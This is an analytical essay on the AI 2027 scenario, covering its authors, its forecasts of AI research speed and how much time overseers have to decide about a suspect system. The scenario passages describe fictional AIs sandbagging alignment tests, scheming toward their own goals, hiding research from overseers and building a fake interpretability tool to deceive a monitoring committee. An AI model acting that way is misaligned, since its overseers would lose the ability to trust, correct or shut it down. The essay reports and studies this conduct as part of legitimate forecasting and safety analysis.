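# AI research speed and the time left for oversight decisions in AI 2027

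## The AI 2027 scenario and the people who oversee its AI

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 onwards, in April 2025. In the story, an American company uses its own AI systems to do AI research, and each system helps to build a better successor. In the course of 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at every cognitive task. Near the end of that year, the people who supervise the work, in the company and in government, find signs that one of the systems is working against them. They have to decide whether to stop using it. While they decide, the AI systems do about a year's worth of research every week.

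### Authors, method and status

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, led the project. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", which foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable and, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, disclaimed credit for the forecast.

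The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of a crisis) and comments from over 100 people. The group also published separate forecasts of computing power, of the date and speed of AI progress, and of the goals AI systems might acquire, but the story's calendar mostly did not come from these forecasts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the forecasts of date and speed came late and served mainly to set out the group's reasoning, partly because moving the events to 2028, or halving their pace, would have required a lot of rewriting. The intervals between events in the story are therefore the group's judgement rather than the output of a calculation.

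The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode) for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives them as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The mode can be well before the median when a forecaster assigns a lot of probability to distant dates. Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

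The authors' confidence also varies with the level of detail. Lifland told AXRP that on the main points (the dates, whether the AI's goals go wrong, how far the government gets involved) they tried to write what they thought most likely. They filled in the rest knowing that any particular detail would probably be wrong, and he recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the specific goals that the AI acquires. They also considered it plausible that the advances of 2027 would come up to about five times faster or slower than in the story, and at the slow end the same advances would take five years.

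AI 2027 has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which branch from a decision in October 2027. Its authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, then returned to the same branching point to find a path on which humans stay in control. They recommend neither ending. They say slowing down is the better of the two choices, but they reject many of the other choices in both branches.

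### The story to October 2027

The American company is OpenBrain, an invention that spared the authors from singling out a real one. Its American competitors trail it by three to nine months. DeepCent, also invented, is the leading Chinese company. OpenBrain's systems come in numbered generations:

| System | When | What is new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025, public in early 2026 | Very good at helping with AI research, poor at long tasks |
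| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly as good as the best human research engineers; training never stops, and OpenBrain does not release it |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Better and faster than any human programmer; much of its reasoning is no longer in text that people can read |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | A single copy is better at AI research than any human; OpenBrain runs 300,000 |
| Agent-5 | Planned in autumn 2027 | The successor that Agent-4 is to design |

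The gains are modest at first. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. Algorithmic progress is the part of AI progress that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. That summer, the Chinese leadership starts to merge the country's AI research into a collective under DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks that do no serious immediate damage, and by late summer DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

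By June OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress each month, and most of its human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. In July it releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. By September, with Agent-4, OpenBrain is making a year of progress each week.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. Training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, which was hard to check. Agent-4 aims to continue AI research and gain influence, and it plans to build Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. AI 2027 tells readers this directly, but the characters have much less evidence. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks (work on making AI goals match human intentions) when testers add random noise to it. Noise should worsen the performance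 of a model that is trying its best, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately underperforming. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes in copies working on unrelated tasks. But the probes give false alarms, and each finding could be harmless on its own.

The alignment researchers circulate a memo explaining the reasons for concern. In October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time.

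### The overseers

The safety team sees the systems most closely but has the least authority over them. It tests them, patches bad behaviour when it finds any, and designs the monitoring, most of which it has to delegate to older AIs. Agent-2 helps to monitor Agent-3, and Agent-3 monitors Agent-4. Humans need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. The team can recommend suspending a system, as it does in September, but cannot order it. The team is also below full strength because some staff sympathetic to AI safety lost their roles or jobs in May, when a Defense Department contract made security clearances compulsory, over concerns that they might leak information.

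OpenBrain's executives decide what the company trains, what it releases and which systems it runs internally, and they could shelve Agent-4 on their own authority. They also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute does not see models that stay in-house. The leadership's problem by September is that Agent-4 handles much of the company's daily operation, including its cybersecurity.

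The AI Futures Project describes the executive branch at the start of 2027 as "basically the only actor that can stop" OpenBrain. The White House could attach conditions to OpenBrain's defence contract, nationalise the company, try to replace its chief executive, or negotiate a treaty with China. It could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to give OpenBrain rival firms' datacentres. Before October, most of its actions protect OpenBrain's secrets or its lead. The exception is an August agreement with the company to have an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, though officials still think a rogue AI is unlikely. Officials depend heavily on OpenBrain's briefings, and in January only a few dozen of them know what Agent-2 can do.

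Congress could legislate, but it learns about Agent-4 from the newspaper. In October it responds by subpoenaing officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority.

After the leak, and because of it, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the last overseer, the Oversight Committee. Several government employees sit on this joint management body alongside the company's leaders. The concerned researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still only two months behind. The scenario's two endings diverge at the committee's decision.

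Information about Agent-4 passes up from Agent-3 to the safety team and then to the executives. It reaches Congress and the public only because somebody breaks the rules. This arrangement causes some of the delay in the story, and would do so at any speed of research.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later over the rest of 2025. That December its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new simulation, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had. The change came mostly from the modelling. The April model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. It also assumed more help from AI before coding was fully automated. About half of that extra help came from a bug, and the other half from a more optimistic interpolation between the present and full automation. Together, these two differences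 accounted for about two years of the shift, while slower measured progress than expected accounted for little more than half a year. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Several newspapers reported that doomsday had been postponed, and the AI Futures Project objected that they had compared its old mode with its new medians.

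Even if superhuman coding arrives later, progress from there to superintelligence may still be fast. With Lifland's settings, the December model gave a 38 per cent chance that this step would be at least as fast as the old model's median. Kokotajlo expected much the same sequence of events, perhaps taking a year or two longer, though he doubted that any company would have a lead like OpenBrain's.

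The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. By then the group was forecasting an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They also reported that, as far as they could tell, China had not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, a missed prediction that bears on the race in the scenario.

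The August forecasts give dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not predict whether anyone will choose to slow it down.

The largest shift came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had investigated the AI company Anthropic from the inside and estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August model had put the chance of so large an effect by then below 4 per cent. The researchers all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes human AI researchers dispensable, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows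 development substantially.

They say they wrote that post in a hurry, and METR's report influenced it more than anything else did. The report covers one company, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the published version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He thinks the acceleration is real, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees more sharply. On his reading of data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI completes in real research are far shorter than the scenario projected, and the gap is widening. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published figures of the same quality, so he and METR are largely looking at different companies.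 The dispute over 2027 is unresolved, but a doubling of speed is far short of what OpenBrain reaches that September.

In the AI 2027 scenario, research becomes fifty times faster while the meetings of the people overseeing it continue at the same pace, which raises the question of whether oversight must fail.

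## How AI 2027 measures the speed of research

The factor of fifty is a value of what AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier, or m. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines m by comparing two versions of the same company, one that uses AI to speed up its research and one that is not allowed to. If the version without AI needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the other makes in one week, m is N. OpenBrain's 50 per cent gain in early 2026 corresponds to an m of 1.5.

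The multiplier counts all the time that research takes, including the hours or days researchers spend waiting for an experiment to finish. A company whose programmers became a hundred times faster would therefore have a multiplier far below 100. The multiplier also measures only progress in algorithms. Neither version of the company may add much computing power, so the comparison excludes gains from bigger datacentres.

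The version without AI must be defined carefully, because companies already use AI in many ways. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it keep AIs in static roles, such as the subject of an experiment or a source of synthetic training data, but the AIs may not contribute ideas or code. They also give it the staff that OpenBrain would have had if its hiring had followed past trends. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers its AI had made redundant, since the version without AI would then be slower. The multiplier is hard to measure in practice because it compares a company with a hypothetical version of itself in the same month, which nobody can observe.

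### Three different speeds

The multiplier is easy to confuse with two other speeds in the story. One is thinking speed, or how fast a single copy of an AI works. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland define this 30x by the time a task takes. The AI finishes a piece of coding in a thirtieth of the time, not counting any wait for experiments, but it need not write or think 30 times faster. By September, the scenario does describe thinking speed, with copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human speed.

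The multiplier starts well below the AIs' thinking speed and rises faster. It is 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. The September figure equals Agent-4's thinking speed only by coincidence, but the two are easy to confuse because the AI Futures Project describes them in almost the same words. It says that a year passes every week inside the collective of AI copies, and that OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4, at 50 times human speed, supply as much labour as 15 million people, but the multiplier is only 50 because the copies share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments.

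Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress because OpenBrain's computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In June, algorithmic progress is 10 times its normal speed, so the average is (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5, which the scenario gives as about 5. The same calculation gives about 25 for September.

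Because of its thinking speed, a copy of Agent-4 has the equivalent of 50 hours to think during its overseers' one-hour meeting, which is more than a human working week. The multiplier instead affects how far the technology advances before their next meeting.

### Nights, days and weeks in research time

Research time is progress expressed as the time that human researchers without AI would have needed for it. To find it, multiply calendar time by m:

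| m | When OpenBrain reaches it | A night away from the office (15 hours) | One day | One week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | Early 2026 | 22 hours | 1.5 days | 10 days |
| 4 | March 2027 | 2.5 days | 4 days | 4 weeks |
| 10 | June 2027 | 6 days | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 25 | August 2027 | 16 days | 25 days | 25 weeks |
| 50 | September 2027 | 31 days | 7 weeks | 50 weeks |

In the June chapter, OpenBrain's best human researchers go to bed every night and wake up to another week of progress. This is roughly right. With research running at ten times normal speed, someone who leaves at six in the evening and returns at nine the next morning misses 150 hours of research time, a little over six days. Eight hours of sleep would account for only about half of that.

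By September, a month's worth of research gets done in the same night. If a committee met on a Monday and again that Friday, research would advance by more than six months' worth between the meetings. How long its members have to decide also depends on when usable evidence arrives and when a decision stops making a difference.

### Diminishing returns

Research time measures effort, and the same effort can achieve less as research advances. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Suppose that this cost has been halving every year with human researchers, and AI then makes research 100 times as fast (m = 100). The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if humans would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days. In both cases, the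 cost would halve five to ten times in total.

A year of progress every week means that OpenBrain achieves in a week what humans could have achieved in a year from the same starting point, with many of the easier discoveries already made. AI does not necessarily improve each week by as much as it did in the whole of 2024. In September the company is close to the limits of what Agent-4's basic design allows. The next large gain has to come from Agent-5, which is to have a substantially different design, perhaps an entirely new one. In the story, this plateau makes the successor more urgent and gives the overseers no rest.

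### The takeoff forecast

The group also uses the multipliers to forecast takeoff, the period between an AI that can do all the coding in AI research and one that far surpasses humans at everything. Lifland told AXRP that this forecast influenced how the milestones are spaced in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027, then estimate how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next with no AI help and no increase in computing power.

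| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Forecast date (80% range) | m | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for the whole of a researcher's job | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
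| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

In AI 2027, "faster and cheaper" means that the company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times faster than the company's best human researcher. "Vastly better" means that a superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the superhuman one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and the company's median researcher.

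To turn human-only years into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from one milestone's value to the next and run a simulation. A simplified version fits on one line. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from a to b over that stretch of work, the calendar time is

(H ÷ a) × (1 − a/b) ÷ ln(b/a).

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, H is 4 years, a is 5 and b is 25. At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of work would take 0.8 years. Because the multiplier rises during the step, the formula gives 0.40 years. A 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the result to 0.34 years. The forecast is 0.3 years. The same formula converts 19 years of human-only work to 0.30 years and 95 years to 0.16, matching the simulation's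 medians.

The human-only times are much less certain than this arithmetic. AI 2027 reaches the four-year figure by averaging over several possibilities. The missing skills may only need new training exercises, which humans could build in about two years. It would take about five years if those exercises need much more computing power, or if the gap is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one.

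The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. If it takes 10 years of research effort to automate a median researcher and 5 more to reach a superhuman one, the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5 squared, from 15 years to almost 34, which adds 19 years. If going from a median to a superhuman researcher takes 10 years instead of 5, the next step takes 60. This sensitivity to the inputs is partly why the ranges are so wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end of a million years for the last step is probably too high.

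AI 2027 also includes forecasts of the first two steps by professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Their combined medians were 0.55 years for the first step and 1 year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in AI 2027's own forecast. With the FutureSearch medians, the overseers would have about a year and a half between superhuman coding and a superintelligent researcher, instead of about eight months.

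### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder comes from a list of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding itself becomes about 100 times faster, while waiting for experiments, discussing results and choosing what to do next hardly speed up at all. Fast coding still helps indirectly. The company can use all its chips for its most urgent project for a while, which they think speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It can also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). They multiply these factors and deduct a little because identical copies of the coder share blind spots. The result is 5.8, and they settle on 5.

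The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 treats this as too high and prefers two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. That choice seems sensible, but it also casts doubt on the 5.8, as AI 2027 acknowledges. Multiplying many separate gains tends to give large answers. When five current and former employees of AI companies estimated the gains one by one, the product averaged 14, but when they estimated the total directly, the average was about 5.

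The estimate of 26 allows for limited computing power. If every researcher worked 30 times faster, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. AI 2027 assumes that a tenfold cut in computing power would reduce research speed to 40 per cent, and works out from this that a thirtyfold cut would reduce it to 22 per cent. Thirty times 22 per cent is about 7. (The formula in the footnote gives 26 per cent and a result nearer 8, a trivial difference compared with the other uncertainties.) AI 2027 then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and roughly halves the result for lack of diversity.

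The evidence behind these inputs is thin. The 40 per cent began as 60 per cent, the median answer from six AI safety researchers in an informal poll. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because they expected researchers at leading companies to depend more on computing power. This slowed the forecast takeoff, since the unadjusted answer would have turned the 7 into about 14. The 2.5 comes from eight acquaintances, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely with people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times faster than one staffed with median researchers. Part of this difference comes from research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). For the step from 25 to 250, AI 2027 extends that part to AIs beyond the human range, an extension that no survey of humans can test.

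### The bottleneck dispute

Together, the three steps compress 118 years of human research into roughly one. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If that part takes up 10 per cent of the work, the whole can never go more than ten times faster. For a multiplier of 50, it has to be below 2 per cent, and for 2,000, below 0.05 per cent. Newman pointed out that AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and he expected some of the work to be hard to automate.

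Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Progress can still more than double if the researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, even though Amdahl's law would seem to cap the speed-up at two. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but real research has many different activities, and excellence at one will not always make up for weakness at another. In an example from the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, AI is no help with 10 out of 200 activities, each of which takes 0.1 per cent of the work, so the multiplier cannot exceed 100.

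Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, pointed out that each milestone is defined by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that leaves an important part of the research job to humans does not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher. On his reading, such an AI probably has to beat humans at nearly everything except vision. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had arrived, but added that such broad milestones might take longer to reach. If he is right, the overseers would have more time to prepare for fast research, but no more time to react once it began.

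The definition leaves open whether limited computing power will slow research. Researchers can run only so many experiments on a fixed number of chips, however good they are. Greenblatt's side conceded that this limit could be very important, but argued that much better research taste and flawless execution might make the same chips over 100 times more useful. Newman still found the very high multipliers hard to believe, though he acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

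Economists and forecasters often frame this question using a number called r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the AIs' value as researchers doubles r times. If r is above 1, improvements on a fixed set of chips come faster and faster; if it is below 1, they slow down. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds they draw on, put it at 2 in 2022 and had lowered his estimate to 1.2 by the time they published. They attribute the difference to his focus on how much less computing power newer methods need to match older results, which they think misses the value of abilities that older methods could never have reached. Erdil and Barnett, writing about a model from the research group Epoch, think that r is near or below 1 after accounting for computing power and data, and that software would become less than ten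 times more efficient before the acceleration died out. AI 2027 considers that too pessimistic. All the evidence on r comes from research involving humans, because nobody has observed AI research without them.

In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that the acceleration would be slow to start. Automating 80 per cent of an engineer's work would at best make the engineer five times as productive, and would speed up research by much less, because research also needs chips and data. He also doubted that AIs could learn everything they need inside a laboratory, and research at fifty times normal speed would leave little opportunity to learn from experience outside it. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, found out that its idle cars would honk at each other in the middle of the night only after it had rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco.

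These objections are strongest against multipliers of 250 and 2,000, but the overseers make their main decision in October 2027, when the multiplier is around 50. If bottlenecks held it to 25, OpenBrain would still do 25 days' worth of research for each day the overseers deliberated. Their situation would change much more if the multiplier never passed 5, or if it took several years to climb from 5 to 50.

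### Research speed in 2026

Measurements of real companies are still near the bottom of the scale. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled compares the company with its own past, so it is not a multiplier in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sense. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for AI's own contribution is closer to one, but it is hard to reconcile with the scenario. The group concluded that reality was five months ahead of the story, yet OpenBrain's multiplier has already reached 2 with the last version of Agent-1, before Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. If the 1.7 refers to overall progress, half of which comes from algorithms, m would be about 2.4. On either reading, a night away from the office means missing between one day and a day and a half of research time.

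The group's earlier figure of 75 per cent measures how fast real developments were following the scenario's calendar. At that pace, events take a third longer to arrive than they do in the scenario. The figure does not imply that real research has three-quarters of OpenBrain's multiplier.

The multiplier's growth rate matters more to overseers than its level in any one month. OpenBrain's rises from 3 in January 2027 to 50 in September, doubling about every two months. A real multiplier of around 2 at the end of 2026 is consistent with the start of that climb or with a slow rise that stays in single figures for years, and one estimate from one company isn't enough to tell which is happening. Naam reads the data from OpenAI and Google as favouring the slow rise. The multiplier would go from 2 to 10 within about five months at the scenario's rate, but would not reach 10 until early 2029 if it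 doubled once a year.

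## What the overseers decide in AI 2027, and when

OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 when officials are briefed on Agent-2 in February 2027, and at least 50 when the Oversight Committee votes on Agent-4 in October. By then, executives and officials have made about a dozen decisions in 2027 on how OpenBrain builds, guards and uses its AI. The AI Futures Project dates these decisions only by month. For months where it gives no multiplier, the table shows the nearest values on either side.

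| Month in 2027 | m | Who decides | Decision | What delays or limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 3 | OpenBrain's executives | Keep Agent-2 in-house after the safety team finds that it might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company | Only a few dozen officials know what it can do |
| February | 3 | The President | Adds security rules to OpenBrain's defence contract and does not nationalise the company | Advisers from the tech industry oppose anything stronger |
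| February, after the theft | 3 | The White House | Puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team | China already has the weights |
| April | 4 to 10 | OpenBrain's executives | Carry on with Agent-3 despite doubts about its honesty | Tests are inconclusive, and the critics have to prove their case |
| May | 4 to 10 | The Defense Department, by contract | Makes security clearances compulsory for anyone working on the models | Staff have two months to get them |
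| July | 10 to 25 | The President | Lets OpenBrain carry on when its American rivals call for immediate regulation | OpenBrain already has his support |
| July | 10 to 25 | OpenBrain's executives | Release Agent-3-mini to the public | Outside evaluators get it one week before release |
| August | 25 | Government and OpenBrain officials | Agree to have an emergency shutdown system for datacentres | Officials think a rogue AI is unlikely |
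| August | 25 | American diplomats | Do not take up China's approaches about arms control | The government would rather increase its lead |
| September | 50 | OpenBrain's executives | Keep Agent-4 running after the safety team's memo | The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind |
| October | 50 to 70 | The White House | Creates the Oversight Committee and keeps OpenBrain's chief executive | It acts after the leak; employees protest against replacing him |
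| October | 50 to 70 | The Oversight Committee | Votes 6–4, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other | The evidence is still inconclusive |

### From the February briefing to the October committee

OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch and officials might find out anyway. The briefing moves AI from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President defers to his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, and settles for extra security requirements.

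These changes "come too late" to stop the theft of Agent-2, but the speed of AI research has little to do with that, because Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. It matters more that in early 2026 OpenBrain mostly blocked its security staff from adopting measures that could slow research. Even after the theft, OpenBrain adds monitoring and encryption to the fast connections between its training datacentres but doesn't throttle them, because that would slow progress too much.

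The two-month deadline for security clearances set in May covers well over a year of research time. The government expedites the paperwork, and most employees get their clearances in time, but one spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps OpenBrain's staff in August. The clearance rule is meant to tighten control over OpenBrain, but it also removes some of the people most worried about safety, which weakens the checks on the company's AI.

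In June, OpenBrain decides to train its existing systems almost continuously rather than start new giant training runs. The AI Futures Project attributes this to limited computing power. Continuous training also leaves overseers with fewer obvious moments to examine a finished system before anyone uses it. That summer, Agent-3 starts to advise executives on strategy, including how to manage the company's relationship with the government.

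By July, OpenBrain's American competitors have realised they cannot keep up and ask for regulations to slow it down. They too are "too late", in this case because the President has already taken OpenBrain's side. The evaluators have only a week to test Agent-3-mini because OpenBrain chose that length. A longer test would have delayed a product launch without necessarily slowing any research. The model is a smaller version of a system that OpenBrain has used internally since March. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs instructions that look alarmingly effective. OpenBrain relies on the model's resistance to being tricked into misbehaving, which is a safeguard only while the model stays on the company's own servers.

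Officials easily dismissed AI when it made research two or three times faster, but they no longer can once it makes research 25 times faster. In August the President asks whether the AIs might betray him, and OpenBrain assures him that they are thoroughly tested and fully obedient. A small group of officials then agrees with the company on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres "where anything suspicious is detected". A month later, Agent-3 detects suspicious behaviour in Agent-4, but nobody in the September or October chapters proposes using the system. The AI Futures Project does not mention whether anyone has built it.

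In September, the concerned researchers make two arguments. First, OpenBrain's usual methods could not reliably remove or detect scheming in models that the safety team had deliberately trained to be misaligned, so they might well miss it in Agent-4. Second, the noise tests and the probes give some reason to think Agent-4 really is scheming. The researchers' opponents answer that such tests give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure datacentre with Agent-3 watching it. The executives hold a series of tense meetings and take an interest in the proposal to shelve Agent-4, but they do not adopt it.

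The overseers are arguably lucky to have this evidence. In a note to the September chapter, the AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4.

After the leak, the White House quickly creates the Oversight Committee by amending a contract it has had with OpenBrain since 2026, so it needs no new law. The amendment takes much less time than setting up the original contract, which the Defense Department's procurement process had slowed.

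### How long the overseers take over Agent-4

If a month passes between the memo and the vote, OpenBrain does just over four years' worth of research in that time at a multiplier of 50.

A month is near the upper end of what the story allows. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a replacement for Agent-4, so the committee must vote early in the month. A later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), retells the autumn of 2027 with more precise dates. The researchers circulate their memo at the end of September, the whistleblower leaks it on 10 October, and OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 soon afterwards. The time from memo to restriction is about two weeks, or a little under two years of research time. The comparison is loose, because in this version OpenBrain acts under public pressure and the White House does not create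 the committee until November.

Even if the month is right, four years overstates how far AI as a whole advances, because overall progress is only about 25 times as fast as normal and Agent-4's design is close to its limits. However, the multiplier rises from 50 to 70 with Agent-4, at some point in October.

What Agent-4 learns in those weeks matters more to the overseers than the exact number of years. Before Agent-4 can build an Agent-5 that serves Agent-4's goals, it has to understand how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. By the time anyone questions it closely in October, it has mostly solved this problem and is hiding the results. In the race ending, it finishes the work and OpenBrain has Agent-5 in November, so a committee that voted a month later might have been voting on Agent-5.

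### The two endings

| Month | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain makes quick fixes; Agent-4 works on its successor | OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, questions old copies, shuts it down and trains Safer-1 (m = 20) |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally (m about 250) and gives it more autonomy; the President refuses a treaty with China | The President transfers most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain; the committee takes control of changes to the AIs' rules |
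| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which humans could have kept control | The US and China consider a deal and do nothing |
| January 2028 | Agent-5 gains influence across government | OpenBrain has Safer-2, its first aligned system of this kind |
| February 2028 | The same | Safer-3 arrives (m = 200); the President chooses to race China |
| April 2028 | The same | Safer-4 arrives; OpenBrain refuses requests for more time |
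| September 2028 | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations | The Vice President rejects control by Congress as too slow |

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally. OpenBrain edits the Spec, its written rules for how its AIs should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4's goals do not change. These fixes are close to the compromise the chief executive had offered the committee, which was extra training and better monitoring at almost full speed. Members of the safety team keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

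OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November "after some debate". From then on, more time for deliberation would help the committee very little, because Agent-5 controls what the members see. It ensures that they see no findings that would make them stop it. It also builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy. That month, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The humans could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December, but nobody in authority tries.

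In both endings, the committee votes in time, while Agent-4 is still the most capable system and Agent-5 does not yet exist. In the race ending, oversight fails because the committee makes the wrong decision by a margin of two votes, and it does not reverse itself in the roughly two months when it still could.

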